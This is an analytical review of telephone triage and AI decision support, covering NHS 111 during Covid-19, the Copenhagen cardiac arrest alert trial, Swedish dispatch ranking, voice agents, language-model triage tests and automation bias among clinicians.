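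At a risk of 6.5%, rating every caller with diabetes as urgent is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless urgent assessment. This would have added at most 40 urgent assessments a day in Yorkshire, a region of 5.3 million people. But needless assessments were more harmful than usual during the pandemic, because clinicians were scarce and a visit could spread the virus.

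### What it meant when somebody rang again

About 9% of the Yorkshire callers rang more than once. Among people who died or needed organ support, the odds of a low-urgency rating on the first call were 1.8 times as high for those who rang twice as for those who rang once, and four times as high for those who rang three or more times.

Part of this pattern is to be expected, because people who go to hospital after the first call have no reason to ring again, while people who stay at home and get worse do. Marincowitz and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the urgency from the last call before the serious outcome. The odds were still about twice as high for two calls and nearly eight times as high for three or more, though the second estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1 to 59.

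Most people who rang again recovered, and their risk of a serious outcome was 3.8%, only slightly higher than the 2.9% for people who rang once. But many repeat callers must have been rated low urgency at first, and the risk for everyone who started with that rating was only 1.3%. A second call is therefore a good reason to doubt a low first rating, and an adviser can act on it without knowing anything about the disease.

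Patrick, another of the four men, was a 60-year-old deputy ward manager with multiple sclerosis. By his partner's account, he spoke to 111 three times in four days. Although he was getting worse, he was told on the last call, which went to the new line, that he no longer needed to isolate and should continue looking after himself. The next day a nurse he worked with told him to call an ambulance at once. The company that took the last call could find no evidence that he had spoken to an adviser.

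### How the script changed

NHS Pathways issued 35 releases in 2020 instead of the usual six or seven. These were some of the changes to the ordinary 111 script:

| Date in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Questions about heart disease, lung disease and diabetes |
| 30 March | A question about pregnancy, and a clinical assessment within two hours for people the NHS had identified as extremely vulnerable |
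| 31 March | Correction of a mistake, so that callers over 65 got the full questions on breathlessness |
| 1 April | Advice on which symptoms to watch for at home |
| 11 May | Covid-19 questions merged into the ordinary symptom pathways |
| 22 May | Loss of taste or smell as a symptom |

Changes to the script followed official advice, clinical guidance and the pressure on services. They could not be based on callers' outcomes, because the data took too long to arrive. According to the expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the findings about diabetes and repeat calls came too late to improve triage even in the later waves. Marincowitz and colleagues published their findings in March 2022.

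One revision changed the meaning of a low-urgency result. Until 30 March, advisers told these callers that the problem could be "safely looked after at home". Afterwards they said that "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home" because, according to the release notes, more people had to be directed to home care. HSSIB found no record of a decision to accept more risk for 111 callers, but advisers could no longer assume that a recommendation to stay at home reflected only the caller's condition.

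On 2 June, Yorkshire began using the version that included loss of taste or smell. Sensitivity then rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, but specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5% and the share of callers rated urgent rose from 38% to 49%. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from rating more callers urgent, not from better identifying who was in danger. The later sensitivity figure is based on only 98 serious outcomes.

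The Covid-19 Response Service reopened in September 2020 for the second wave and again in January 2022. Its developers updated the list of symptoms but never added a question about other illnesses.

### What advisers could have known

Nobody on the phones in March 2020 could have known that some patients' oxygen would fall dangerously low without making them breathless. But HSSIB reports that doctors suspected early on that diabetes was a risk, although national documents confirming it appeared only after Dr C's calls. The health service had added diabetes to the ordinary 111 script three days before he first rang. By 24 April, a draft of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Coronavirus Call Flow Diagram* (2020) included an information text saying that diabetes, cancer and chronic lung disease made the illness more severe, but advisers on the new line still had no question to ask about any of them.

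Recruits who had never seen NHS Pathways could not compare the two scripts. But they knew that the disease was new, and they could hear a caller say that he was diabetic, getting worse or ringing for the third time. They could not diagnose anyone from this, but it was enough reason to ask for a clinician. If a clinician is available, asking for one is the safest way to depart from an untested script.

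Supervisors could also have learned from such calls if they had been able to listen to them. One company did not record its calls until 7 April because it assumed that the terms of the influenza contract applied, which made recording an optional extra. NHS England has since told HSSIB that the dormant contract for the next pandemic includes recording, but that officials will decide at the time whether to use it.

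## The Copenhagen trial of an AI alert for cardiac arrest

Copenhagen's emergency medical service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, used its archive of recorded calls to build an AI tool. Its slides *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkendelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017) report that about 1,300 people a year had a cardiac arrest in the region, and that in some 230 of these cases neither the caller nor the dispatcher realised it. The slides also say that in 2016 the service began working with Corti, a new Danish company whose software looked for patterns in speech.

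A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else always makes the call. Dispatchers have to recognise the arrest and get the caller to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), because the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without it. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether dispatchers recognised more arrests when machine-learning software alerted them. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics.

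### From speech to alert

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool worked. One program transcribed the call, and a second used the transcript to estimate the probability of cardiac arrest. The second program updated its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the caller said that the patient was unconscious, the probability rose, and if the caller then mentioned blue lips, it could pass a fixed threshold. When it did, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

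The developers had trained the software on calls from 2014. An earlier version also used background sounds, because some patients in cardiac arrest gasp in a distinctive way. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar noises and set off false alarms, so the final version used only words.

The alert used in the trial gave no reason or probability, and fewer than one in five alerts were correct. The 2017 slides had shown a more informative mock-up, in which a relative describes snoring breaths and the screen shows a probability of over 90% and suggests chest compressions.

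Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. Blomberg and colleagues write that a dispatcher who heeded the alert should immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), who include two of the tool's initiators, describe a step that takes far fewer resources. In *To explain or not to explain?*, they write that the dispatcher had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert.

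### Hiding half of the alerts

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the software suspected an arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert or the computer only stored the time. A dispatcher who saw no alert therefore could not tell whether the software had not suspected an arrest, the trial had withheld the alert, or the software had not processed the call. The server was too small and processed only 75% of the calls.

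The software flagged 5,242 eligible calls, but the main analysis covers only 654. Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,283 calls because the national cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. They excluded another 305 for reasons such as a repeat call about the same patient or a caller who had already started CPR.

The trial dropped seven-eighths of the calls after randomisation. It was testing whether dispatchers recognised real arrests, and most of the dropped calls did not involve one. What appears on a dispatcher's screen should not affect whether a patient's heart has stopped, so the two groups remain comparable. However, the comparison leaves out all arrests that the software failed to flag and the effect of false alerts, including whether dispatchers trusted them too much.

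| Confirmed arrests that the software flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but they took just as long to recognise it when the alert was hidden.

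The result is credible partly because it went against the hopes of the researchers, including Blomberg, who had led the work on the tool. Zicari and colleagues also reproduced the findings from an anonymised dataset. The service had nevertheless begun using the tool routinely in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial was published.

### Better software, same recognition

Over all the calls it processed, the software had found more arrests than the dispatchers:

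| 169,049 calls, including 1,110 arrests | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Showing dispatchers the output of a more sensitive tool barely helped them, in large part because the arrests the software flagged were also the ones dispatchers found easiest to recognise. They recognised 90.5% of these with the alert hidden, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. Zicari and colleagues report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer.

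This overlap is to be expected from a tool that relies on the conversation. If a dispatcher suspects an arrest and asks about breathing, the conversation starts to resemble earlier arrest calls, so the dispatcher's own suspicion may trigger the alert. If the dispatcher never asks, the software has no answer to analyse, and it did not prompt the dispatcher to ask as an ordinary script would.

The trial therefore had little room to show an improvement. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size by assuming a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study of recorded calls. But with 90.5% recognition in the hidden group, even perfect obedience to the alert could have added only 9.5 points. Halving the number of missed arrests would have been a more realistic success, and a trial of this size had about a two-in-three chance of detecting that. It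 had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter.

The results suggest an effect of about that smaller size. When dispatchers could see the alerts, they missed 22 of 318 arrests. They would have missed 30 at the rate of the group whose alerts were hidden. The difference of 2.6 percentage points has a confidence interval from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the alert may have prevented no misses or more than half of them.

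The trial's design could also have distorted the comparison. The same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the visible alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would hide a benefit. But a blank screen may have falsely reassured some of them, which would make the alert look more useful than it was.

Patients also lost time after dispatchers had recognised the arrest. With the alert shown, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they recognised another 90 without starting CPR instructions. In some of those 90 cases the caller could not reach the patient, and in others the caller was a health worker who may have needed no instructions. Even so, an alert that only flags an arrest does little for a caller who then gets no help with chest compressions.

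### What heeding every alert would have cost

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in one group and 32 in the other. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

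Of the 4,283 patients with false alerts, 2,764 got a full response anyway. Sending a full response to the rest would have increased ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people.

The true number of responses to false alerts per additional arrest recognised may be lower than 28. The 1,519 responses come from all the false alerts, but the 54 arrests come only from the calls in the main analysis. Over all processed calls, the gap between 85.0% and 77.5% amounts to about 83 arrests, which would lower the figure to 18 responses per arrest. If dispatchers had obeyed the alerts, they would also have recognised the arrests they caught anyway about 20 seconds sooner.

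Either figure looks acceptable compared with the 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case that Manten and colleagues cited for heart attacks. But recognising an arrest usually doesn't save the patient, since fewer than one in ten generally survive. If recognition during the call raised the chance of survival by five percentage points, which is probably generous, 54 more recognised arrests would mean about three more survivors. Each extra survivor would have required about 560 extra responses. Most of these would have been harmless, but a physician sent to a false arrest may be unavailable for a real emergency, and the trial didn't measure how often that would happen.

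### Was ignoring the alerts a mistake?

About 18% of all alerts were correct, but the share was much lower when the dispatcher was unconvinced. Dispatchers missed 54 flagged arrests and declined to send a full response to 1,519 patients with false alerts, so only about one in 29 of the disputed alerts was a real arrest. If all errors counted equally, it would clearly have been better to follow the dispatchers in these disagreements. Only the far greater harm of a missed arrest can justify overruling them.

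The dispatchers would have learned from experience to expect little from the alert. About 65 of them handled the 2,581 calls in which it appeared, or roughly 40 each on average over 16 months. About 33 of those 40 alerts were false. Of the seven or so real arrests, a dispatcher would have recognised nearly all without help. Dispatchers missed an arrest despite a visible alert in only 22 analysed calls, so most probably never had a call in which obeying the alert would have corrected their mistake. Those who did might not have learned of it, because ambulance crews had no regular way of telling dispatchers what they found.

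Zicari and colleagues argue that making dispatchers follow every alert could be expected to save more lives than letting them ignore it. That is probably true if ambulances and physicians are plentiful, but the argument is weaker when they are scarce. They also present the choice as either obeying the alert or ignoring it.

As a third option, dispatchers could ask the two questions again. If this took 15 seconds, doing it for all 5,242 alerts would have added only about 22 hours of call time over 16 months. A one-in-29 chance of an arrest is too small to justify a full response to every alert, but it easily justifies 15 seconds of questions. A dispatcher who ignored an alert without asking again was therefore making a mistake, even if the patient turned out to be fine.

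How often this happened is unclear. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but a dispatcher who asked again and was told the patient was breathing would have produced the same result. Relatives often mistake an arrest patient's gasps for normal breathing. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the alerts had so little influence.

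The lead researcher introduced the tool to dispatchers in one-hour sessions at four staff meetings, and the service then showed them every alert for a month before the trial began. Blomberg and colleagues later wished they had trained the dispatchers more. Zicari and colleagues wondered whether a sound would have conveyed more urgency, and whether the dispatchers who helped design the alert had preferred one that was easy to ignore.

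Dispatchers might find an alert easier to judge if they knew when the software tends to fail. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the software's errors during the trial period. In 31% of the arrests it missed, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller reported normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier. In 28% of the false alarms, the caller described the patient as unconscious, and in 13% the person had clearly been dead for some time.

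The developers had trained the software only on Danish, but some dispatchers could also speak English or German. When a caller spoke a language other than Danish, the lack of an alert was therefore especially weak evidence against a cardiac arrest.

### A Swedish trial in which staff took the advice

Dispatchers do sometimes take AI advice into account. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two Swedish regions, where several low-priority patients are sometimes waiting when an ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these comparisons, the software marked the patient at highest risk, using the nurses' notes and the answers they had entered in their triage script. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and chose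 which patient would get the ambulance.

When dispatchers could see the software's ranking, they sent the ambulance to its top-ranked patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when they could not. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient had the worst vital signs when the crew measured them. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it, while choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7%. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been correct in 72.2%. The gap between 68.3% and 72.2% comes entirely from the roughly one-fifth of cases in which they departed from the advice, so in those cases they were correct about 20 percentage points less often than the software.

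One likely reason for the higher compliance is that even a wrong ranking did not use up an extra ambulance, since the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The dispatcher had also asked for help with a choice she had to make, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted dispatchers who might already have formed an opinion about the call.

Some of the Swedish dispatchers seem to have tried to get around the trial to see the advice. In 350 comparisons, staff broke the protocol by not sending an ambulance before comparing the same patients again. Of these comparisons, 200 had started in the group without advice, which suggests that staff were pressing the button again in the hope of seeing the ranking.

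The improvement is uncertain. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that the odds ratio of 1.28 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63) could become non-significant with a different random seed for filling in missing data. Better ranking by vital signs also does not show that more patients survived.

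Amann and colleagues suggested that the Copenhagen dispatchers distrusted the alert partly because it gave neither reasons nor a level of confidence. One proposed remedy is to show the level of confidence, as the software in the Swedish trial did. It marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and orange when it was low. The red choices were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed them hardly more often (81.7% against 80.3%). Showing confidence will not help much unless staff learn what it means.

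Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only these two randomised trials. No trial seems to have tested a redesigned cardiac arrest alert, more thorough dispatcher training or compulsory repeat questions. Their review also covers an evaluation by Byrsell and colleagues of a cardiac arrest model already in use. The model recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers, again a lead of about 20 seconds. Because the evaluation covered the software alone, it cannot show whether dispatchers would use the model.

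### Stroke models and the same problem with rare conditions

Researchers in Copenhagen have since built a model for recognising stroke in calls to the 1813 helpline. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance on recorded calls with that of the call takers. According to a review, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, the model had a sensitivity of 63.0%, compared with 52.7% for the call takers, and a positive predictive value of 24.9%, compared with 17.1%. The stroke model did better on both measures, whereas the cardiac arrest model caught more arrests but also raised more false alarms. That should make the stroke model's alerts easier to trust, but no one in the study saw them during a call.

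The same review cites an estimate by Scholz and colleagues that speech recognition software could increase the use of clot-dissolving treatment by 5%. Given the results of the cardiac arrest trial, such an estimate needs evidence that call takers will act on what the software finds.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model that combines transcripts of emergency calls in Bergen with patients' hospital records and prescriptions, which an operator normally cannot see during the call. The model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed. Medical history can add information even when the operator hasn't asked the right questions, so such a model may be less likely to miss the same patients as the staff.

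The stroke model's false alarms would be a serious problem in live use. Strokes made up 23% of the calls in the study, but only about 1% of Bergen's emergency calls concern a stroke. Among 10,000 calls with 100 strokes, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 2,100 alerts, of which 81, or one in 26, would be right. That rate is much worse than the one in Copenhagen. Iversen and colleagues have not yet adjusted the model's threshold for live calls. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alerts but more missed strokes.

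## AI on nurse triage lines and the effect of wrong AI advice on trained staff

In Copenhagen, software monitored calls while dispatchers handled them, and its alerts barely changed what the dispatchers did. By late 2026, other services were using a voice agent or an app to question patients first, and only some patients then reached a nurse or doctor. Those staff depend on the AI for some of their information about the patient as well as for advice.

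### Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina has a phone line that gives people a nurse's advice during cancer treatment. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations. In a pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*.

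The agent, Sage, made by Ellipsis Health, collects information from callers and filters out requests that need no clinical knowledge, such as changing an appointment. On that description it assigns no urgency level, but it still makes a triage decision, because people mention symptoms while asking about other things. For example, a woman on chemotherapy might call to move her Thursday appointment because she has felt shivery since the morning. Yesil points out that even a low fever in such a patient can signal a life-threatening infection. If the agent treats her call as scheduling, no nurse hears it, so nobody can override the agent's decision.

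About 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go straight to a nurse. Most of them may have been administrative, and some may have reached a nurse later. But if one in 100 of these calls involved an urgent symptom that the agent missed, that would be about five callers per 1,000, and the pilot's figures would be the same. Duke expects to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year, roughly the work of three and a half full-time nurses. These figures measure workload, and Yesil wants health systems to track whether the agent escalates the right patients and what happens to them afterwards.

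According to Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, a model that does well in a demonstration must still be shown to work on Duke's own patient data and in its clinical routines. This sensible standard establishes a validated scope before anyone relies on the tool. Duke does not seem to have published such results for the voice agent, so outsiders cannot tell how many symptoms it misses.

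Sage may also take on more of the assessment. In April 2026, Ellipsis Health announced that it would build triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, into the agent, but it is unclear whether Duke's version uses them. Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager* reports Ellipsis's claim that Sage adjusts its tone to the patient's emotional state. That might encourage callers to say more, but it is a different skill from noticing the gasps and hurried speech that Dutch nurses listened for.

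*When AI picks up*, from another vendor, Infermedica, describes a system in which the AI does recommend an urgency level. A voice agent asks about symptoms, and the nurse sees a summary while she talks to the patient. The software suggests further questions, and the last screen shows its recommended level beside the nurse's own. A service that stores both levels can count how often nurses override the software and check those overrides against outcomes, as Meehl wanted. The drawback is that the nurse starts from the agent's account of the symptoms rather than the patient's.

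### AI triage in the NHS App

England plans to let the software decide more. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published in July 2026, describes a tool in the NHS App that asks about a patient's condition and adapts its questions to the answers. The tool then either directs the patient to a GP appointment, pharmacy, emergency department, community service or self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to decide which patients come first. Some patients can therefore get an answer from the app without a clinician reviewing their case.

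NHS England tried the tool at one GP partnership with 23,000 patients in rural Sussex. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients were as satisfied as before. The tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028.

One would expect a shorter phone queue if patients typed their problems into an app instead of ringing, however well or badly the app sorted them. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply moved online, or whether the practice had less work overall. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, adds that nobody has independently published the 29% figure.

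A doctor at the Sussex practice said of the tool, "It hasn't replaced our judgement". That is true for patients whose answers he sees, but he assesses those the app sends to a pharmacy or tells to stay at home only if they contact the practice again. NHS England could follow these patients through hospital records, as researchers did for adults whom NHS 111 had advised to look after themselves.

Patients can still ring their practice, and many will. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, only 49% of the public were willing to use the feature. If these people are younger or healthier than the rest, early results will not show how the tool performs once older and sicker patients use it.

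### Language models and twenty invented patients

Researchers have tested general-purpose language models on cases like those that reach Duke's nurses. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short cases about women with side effects of treatment for gynaecological cancer. Three consultants used a British triage script for cancer patients to rate each case red (urgent assessment the same day), amber (a review within 24 hours) or green (advice at home), and they agreed on all 20. The researchers then pasted each case into three publicly available AI tools on 29 September 2026 and asked whether the patient could stay at home.

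| | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cases rated red | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Amber and green cases rated correctly | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Cases overtriaged | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cases undertriaged | 2 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three AI tools missed any of the 12 urgent cases. The undertriage was mild, since it meant failing to recommend a planned review within 24 hours for diarrhoea or tingling. The tools were right in 70% to 80% of all cases, but a tool that told every patient to come in the same day would have been right in 60% and would also have caught every urgent case. The sample of urgent cases was also small. Even if it was drawn at random from urgent calls, a tool that misses a quarter of such calls could plausibly have got all 12 right.

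Larger tests found more misses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested a model on Japanese symptom descriptions and found that adjusting it to answer more consistently did not stop it from undertriaging dangerous ones.

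Results on real patients have also been less impressive. Psilopatis and colleagues cite an evaluation of nearly 40,000 emergency department visits in which seven language models agreed only moderately with physicians' urgency ratings. The models rated some visits too urgent and others not urgent enough.

### What a written case leaves out

A written case gives the model every fact it needs, whereas call takers have to ask for the facts, as the Dutch test with actors showed. The tools in the gynaecological test had no chance to ask questions. Psilopatis and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings concern advice to clinicians, not conversations with callers.

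The way they wrote the cases made the test even easier. A junior doctor built them from the symptom headings of the script that the consultants used to rate them, so the script already covered the important facts. Such a case would not have included William Mead's cry or the instructions that Muluembet Yohanes's hospital had given her. The consultants' complete agreement also suggests that the cases were clear. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, deliberately included atypical cases with misleading clues. That is a better test, although it is limited to the kinds of atypical case the researchers could think of.

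*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (2025) came closer to practice by using real conversations from an emergency department, but here too, someone other than the models had already asked the questions. The test covered only the three less urgent levels of a five-level scale, so it could not show whether the models recognise the sickest patients.

Tests using invented cases also misrepresent the proportion of callers who need urgent assessment. In the gynaecological test, 60% of the patients needed it. ChatGPT rated two of the eight milder cases as urgent. If 50 callers in 1,000 needed urgent assessment and the tool wrongly rated a quarter of the others as urgent, only about one in six of its roughly 290 urgent ratings would be right. Nurses using such a tool might learn to discount its advice, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have done.

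The nurse also loses information when she reads a summary instead of taking the call. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, describe interviews with Swedish nurses who had moved from phone calls to text messages and could no longer judge urgency from a patient's tone, breathing or hesitation. In another trial of chat-based triage, nurses were unsure how to interpret symptoms that patients had ticked on a form but that were unrelated to their complaint. Luo and Lu worry that nurses will end up confirming decisions an algorithm has already made.

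### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The best-known medical experiment on it is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image appeared beside a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

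| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied average over the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

An inexperienced radiologist given the 12 wrong suggestions would still have read about two of those mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one five or six. The last column is the average of the two percentages, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right in 70% of the 40 cases. The less experienced radiologists did worse than that. The most experienced did about as well, so checking the images themselves added almost nothing to their overall accuracy.

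These figures do not predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make and that no patient depended on the readings. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% is also the difference between scores with right suggestions and scores with wrong ones, so part of it may come from right suggestions raising scores rather than wrong ones lowering them.

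After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists, who got about eight in ten right themselves, had some reason to think the software was better. They wrongly assumed that its record would continue, and nothing on the screen showed that it had ended. A triage nurse would be in the same position if an AI tool handled a hundred ordinary callers well and then assessed one unlike any it had been tested on.

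A wrong "all clear" can be as harmful as a wrong suggestion. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without help. On a triage line, a low urgency level or the label "scheduling" could have the same effect as a missing mark.

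The best evidence for combining people and AI also comes from mammography. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their images read by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual practice. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under usual practice, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the lighter workload did not leave more cancers undetected. MASAI used the software for the kind of screening it was designed for and tested it together with the readers. Neither Duke nor NHS England has published anything comparable for triage.

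### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and users can ask them questions. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. Half of them got the model's ordinary suggestions. The other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

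Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals. They report that correct AI advice made participants ten times as likely to decide correctly. They presumably mean ten times the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would require a starting point below 10%. Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help.

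There is less evidence on how staff experience changes the effect of AI advice for language models than for mammograms. Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong AI output. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in how much the model helped intermediate and senior physicians (p = 0.10), but with only 42 physicians it could easily have missed one. If inexperienced staff are more easily misled, the lay advisers on NHS 111 would need more protection than nurses, but none of these experiments included anyone like them.

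Doctors also ignore good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In both trials, the physicians may have been unable to tell which advice they should follow.

Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. An operator who calls a supervising doctor could therefore be misled too, but the doctor can ask the operator how the caller sounded and may admit to never having seen such a case.

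*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in real clinics. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, much as an intake agent does before a nurse takes over. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment and did hardly better than chance, so the doctors do not seem to have been copying it. However, the researchers did not plant errors. If the chatbot was usually right, doctors who trusted it completely could have written much the same notes as doctors who checked everything.

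### Explanations, warnings and a first opinion

Explaining the software's recommendations may not help staff spot bad ones, although designers often propose it for that purpose. Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to Sánchez, one reason is that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. The format of an explanation may matter, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that most earlier research scored the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations affected physicians.

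Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This hypothesis fits the trials but has not been tested. In triage, it would favour prompts such as "ask whether she has a fever" over a bare "low urgency". The nurse can ask the caller at once, and the answer is useful even if the software's basis for suggesting the question was poor.

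There is little evidence that general warnings about AI mistakes help. Physicians who had taken the thorough 20-hour course still followed AI advice containing planted errors. Confidence colours made little difference to the Swedish dispatchers, although a warning attached to a particular recommendation ought to work better than a general one.

Another proposal is that staff should make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Liu and colleagues describe a training method in which junior doctors state their own reasoning first. The order makes sense, because a nurse who has already chosen "within the hour" will notice when the software recommends self-care. None of the nine studies that Sánchez appraised compares this order with the reverse. The orthopaedic physicians diagnosed each case alone before they saw the model's help, but no group saw the help first, so the study cannot show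 whether the order protected anyone.

When AI interviews the patient first, a nurse has more difficulty forming an independent opinion. She can more easily ignore a recommended level than a summary that is her main source of information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and found signs of overreliance there too.

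### Cases that look ordinary to the person checking

Services often answer worries about AI by promising that a human will check its output. How much this protects patients depends on whether the human is more likely to intervene when the software is wrong. Suppose an AI tool recommends urgency levels for 1,000 callers. It gets 2% wrong among the 900 who resemble the patients it was tested on, and 30% wrong among the 100 who don't. Nurses correct half of the errors in the first group but only a fifth in the second, because the summaries look just as orderly and the nurses don't know which questions the tool failed to ask.

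| | 900 familiar callers | 100 unfamiliar callers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Still wrong after the nurses' check | 9 | 24 | 33 |
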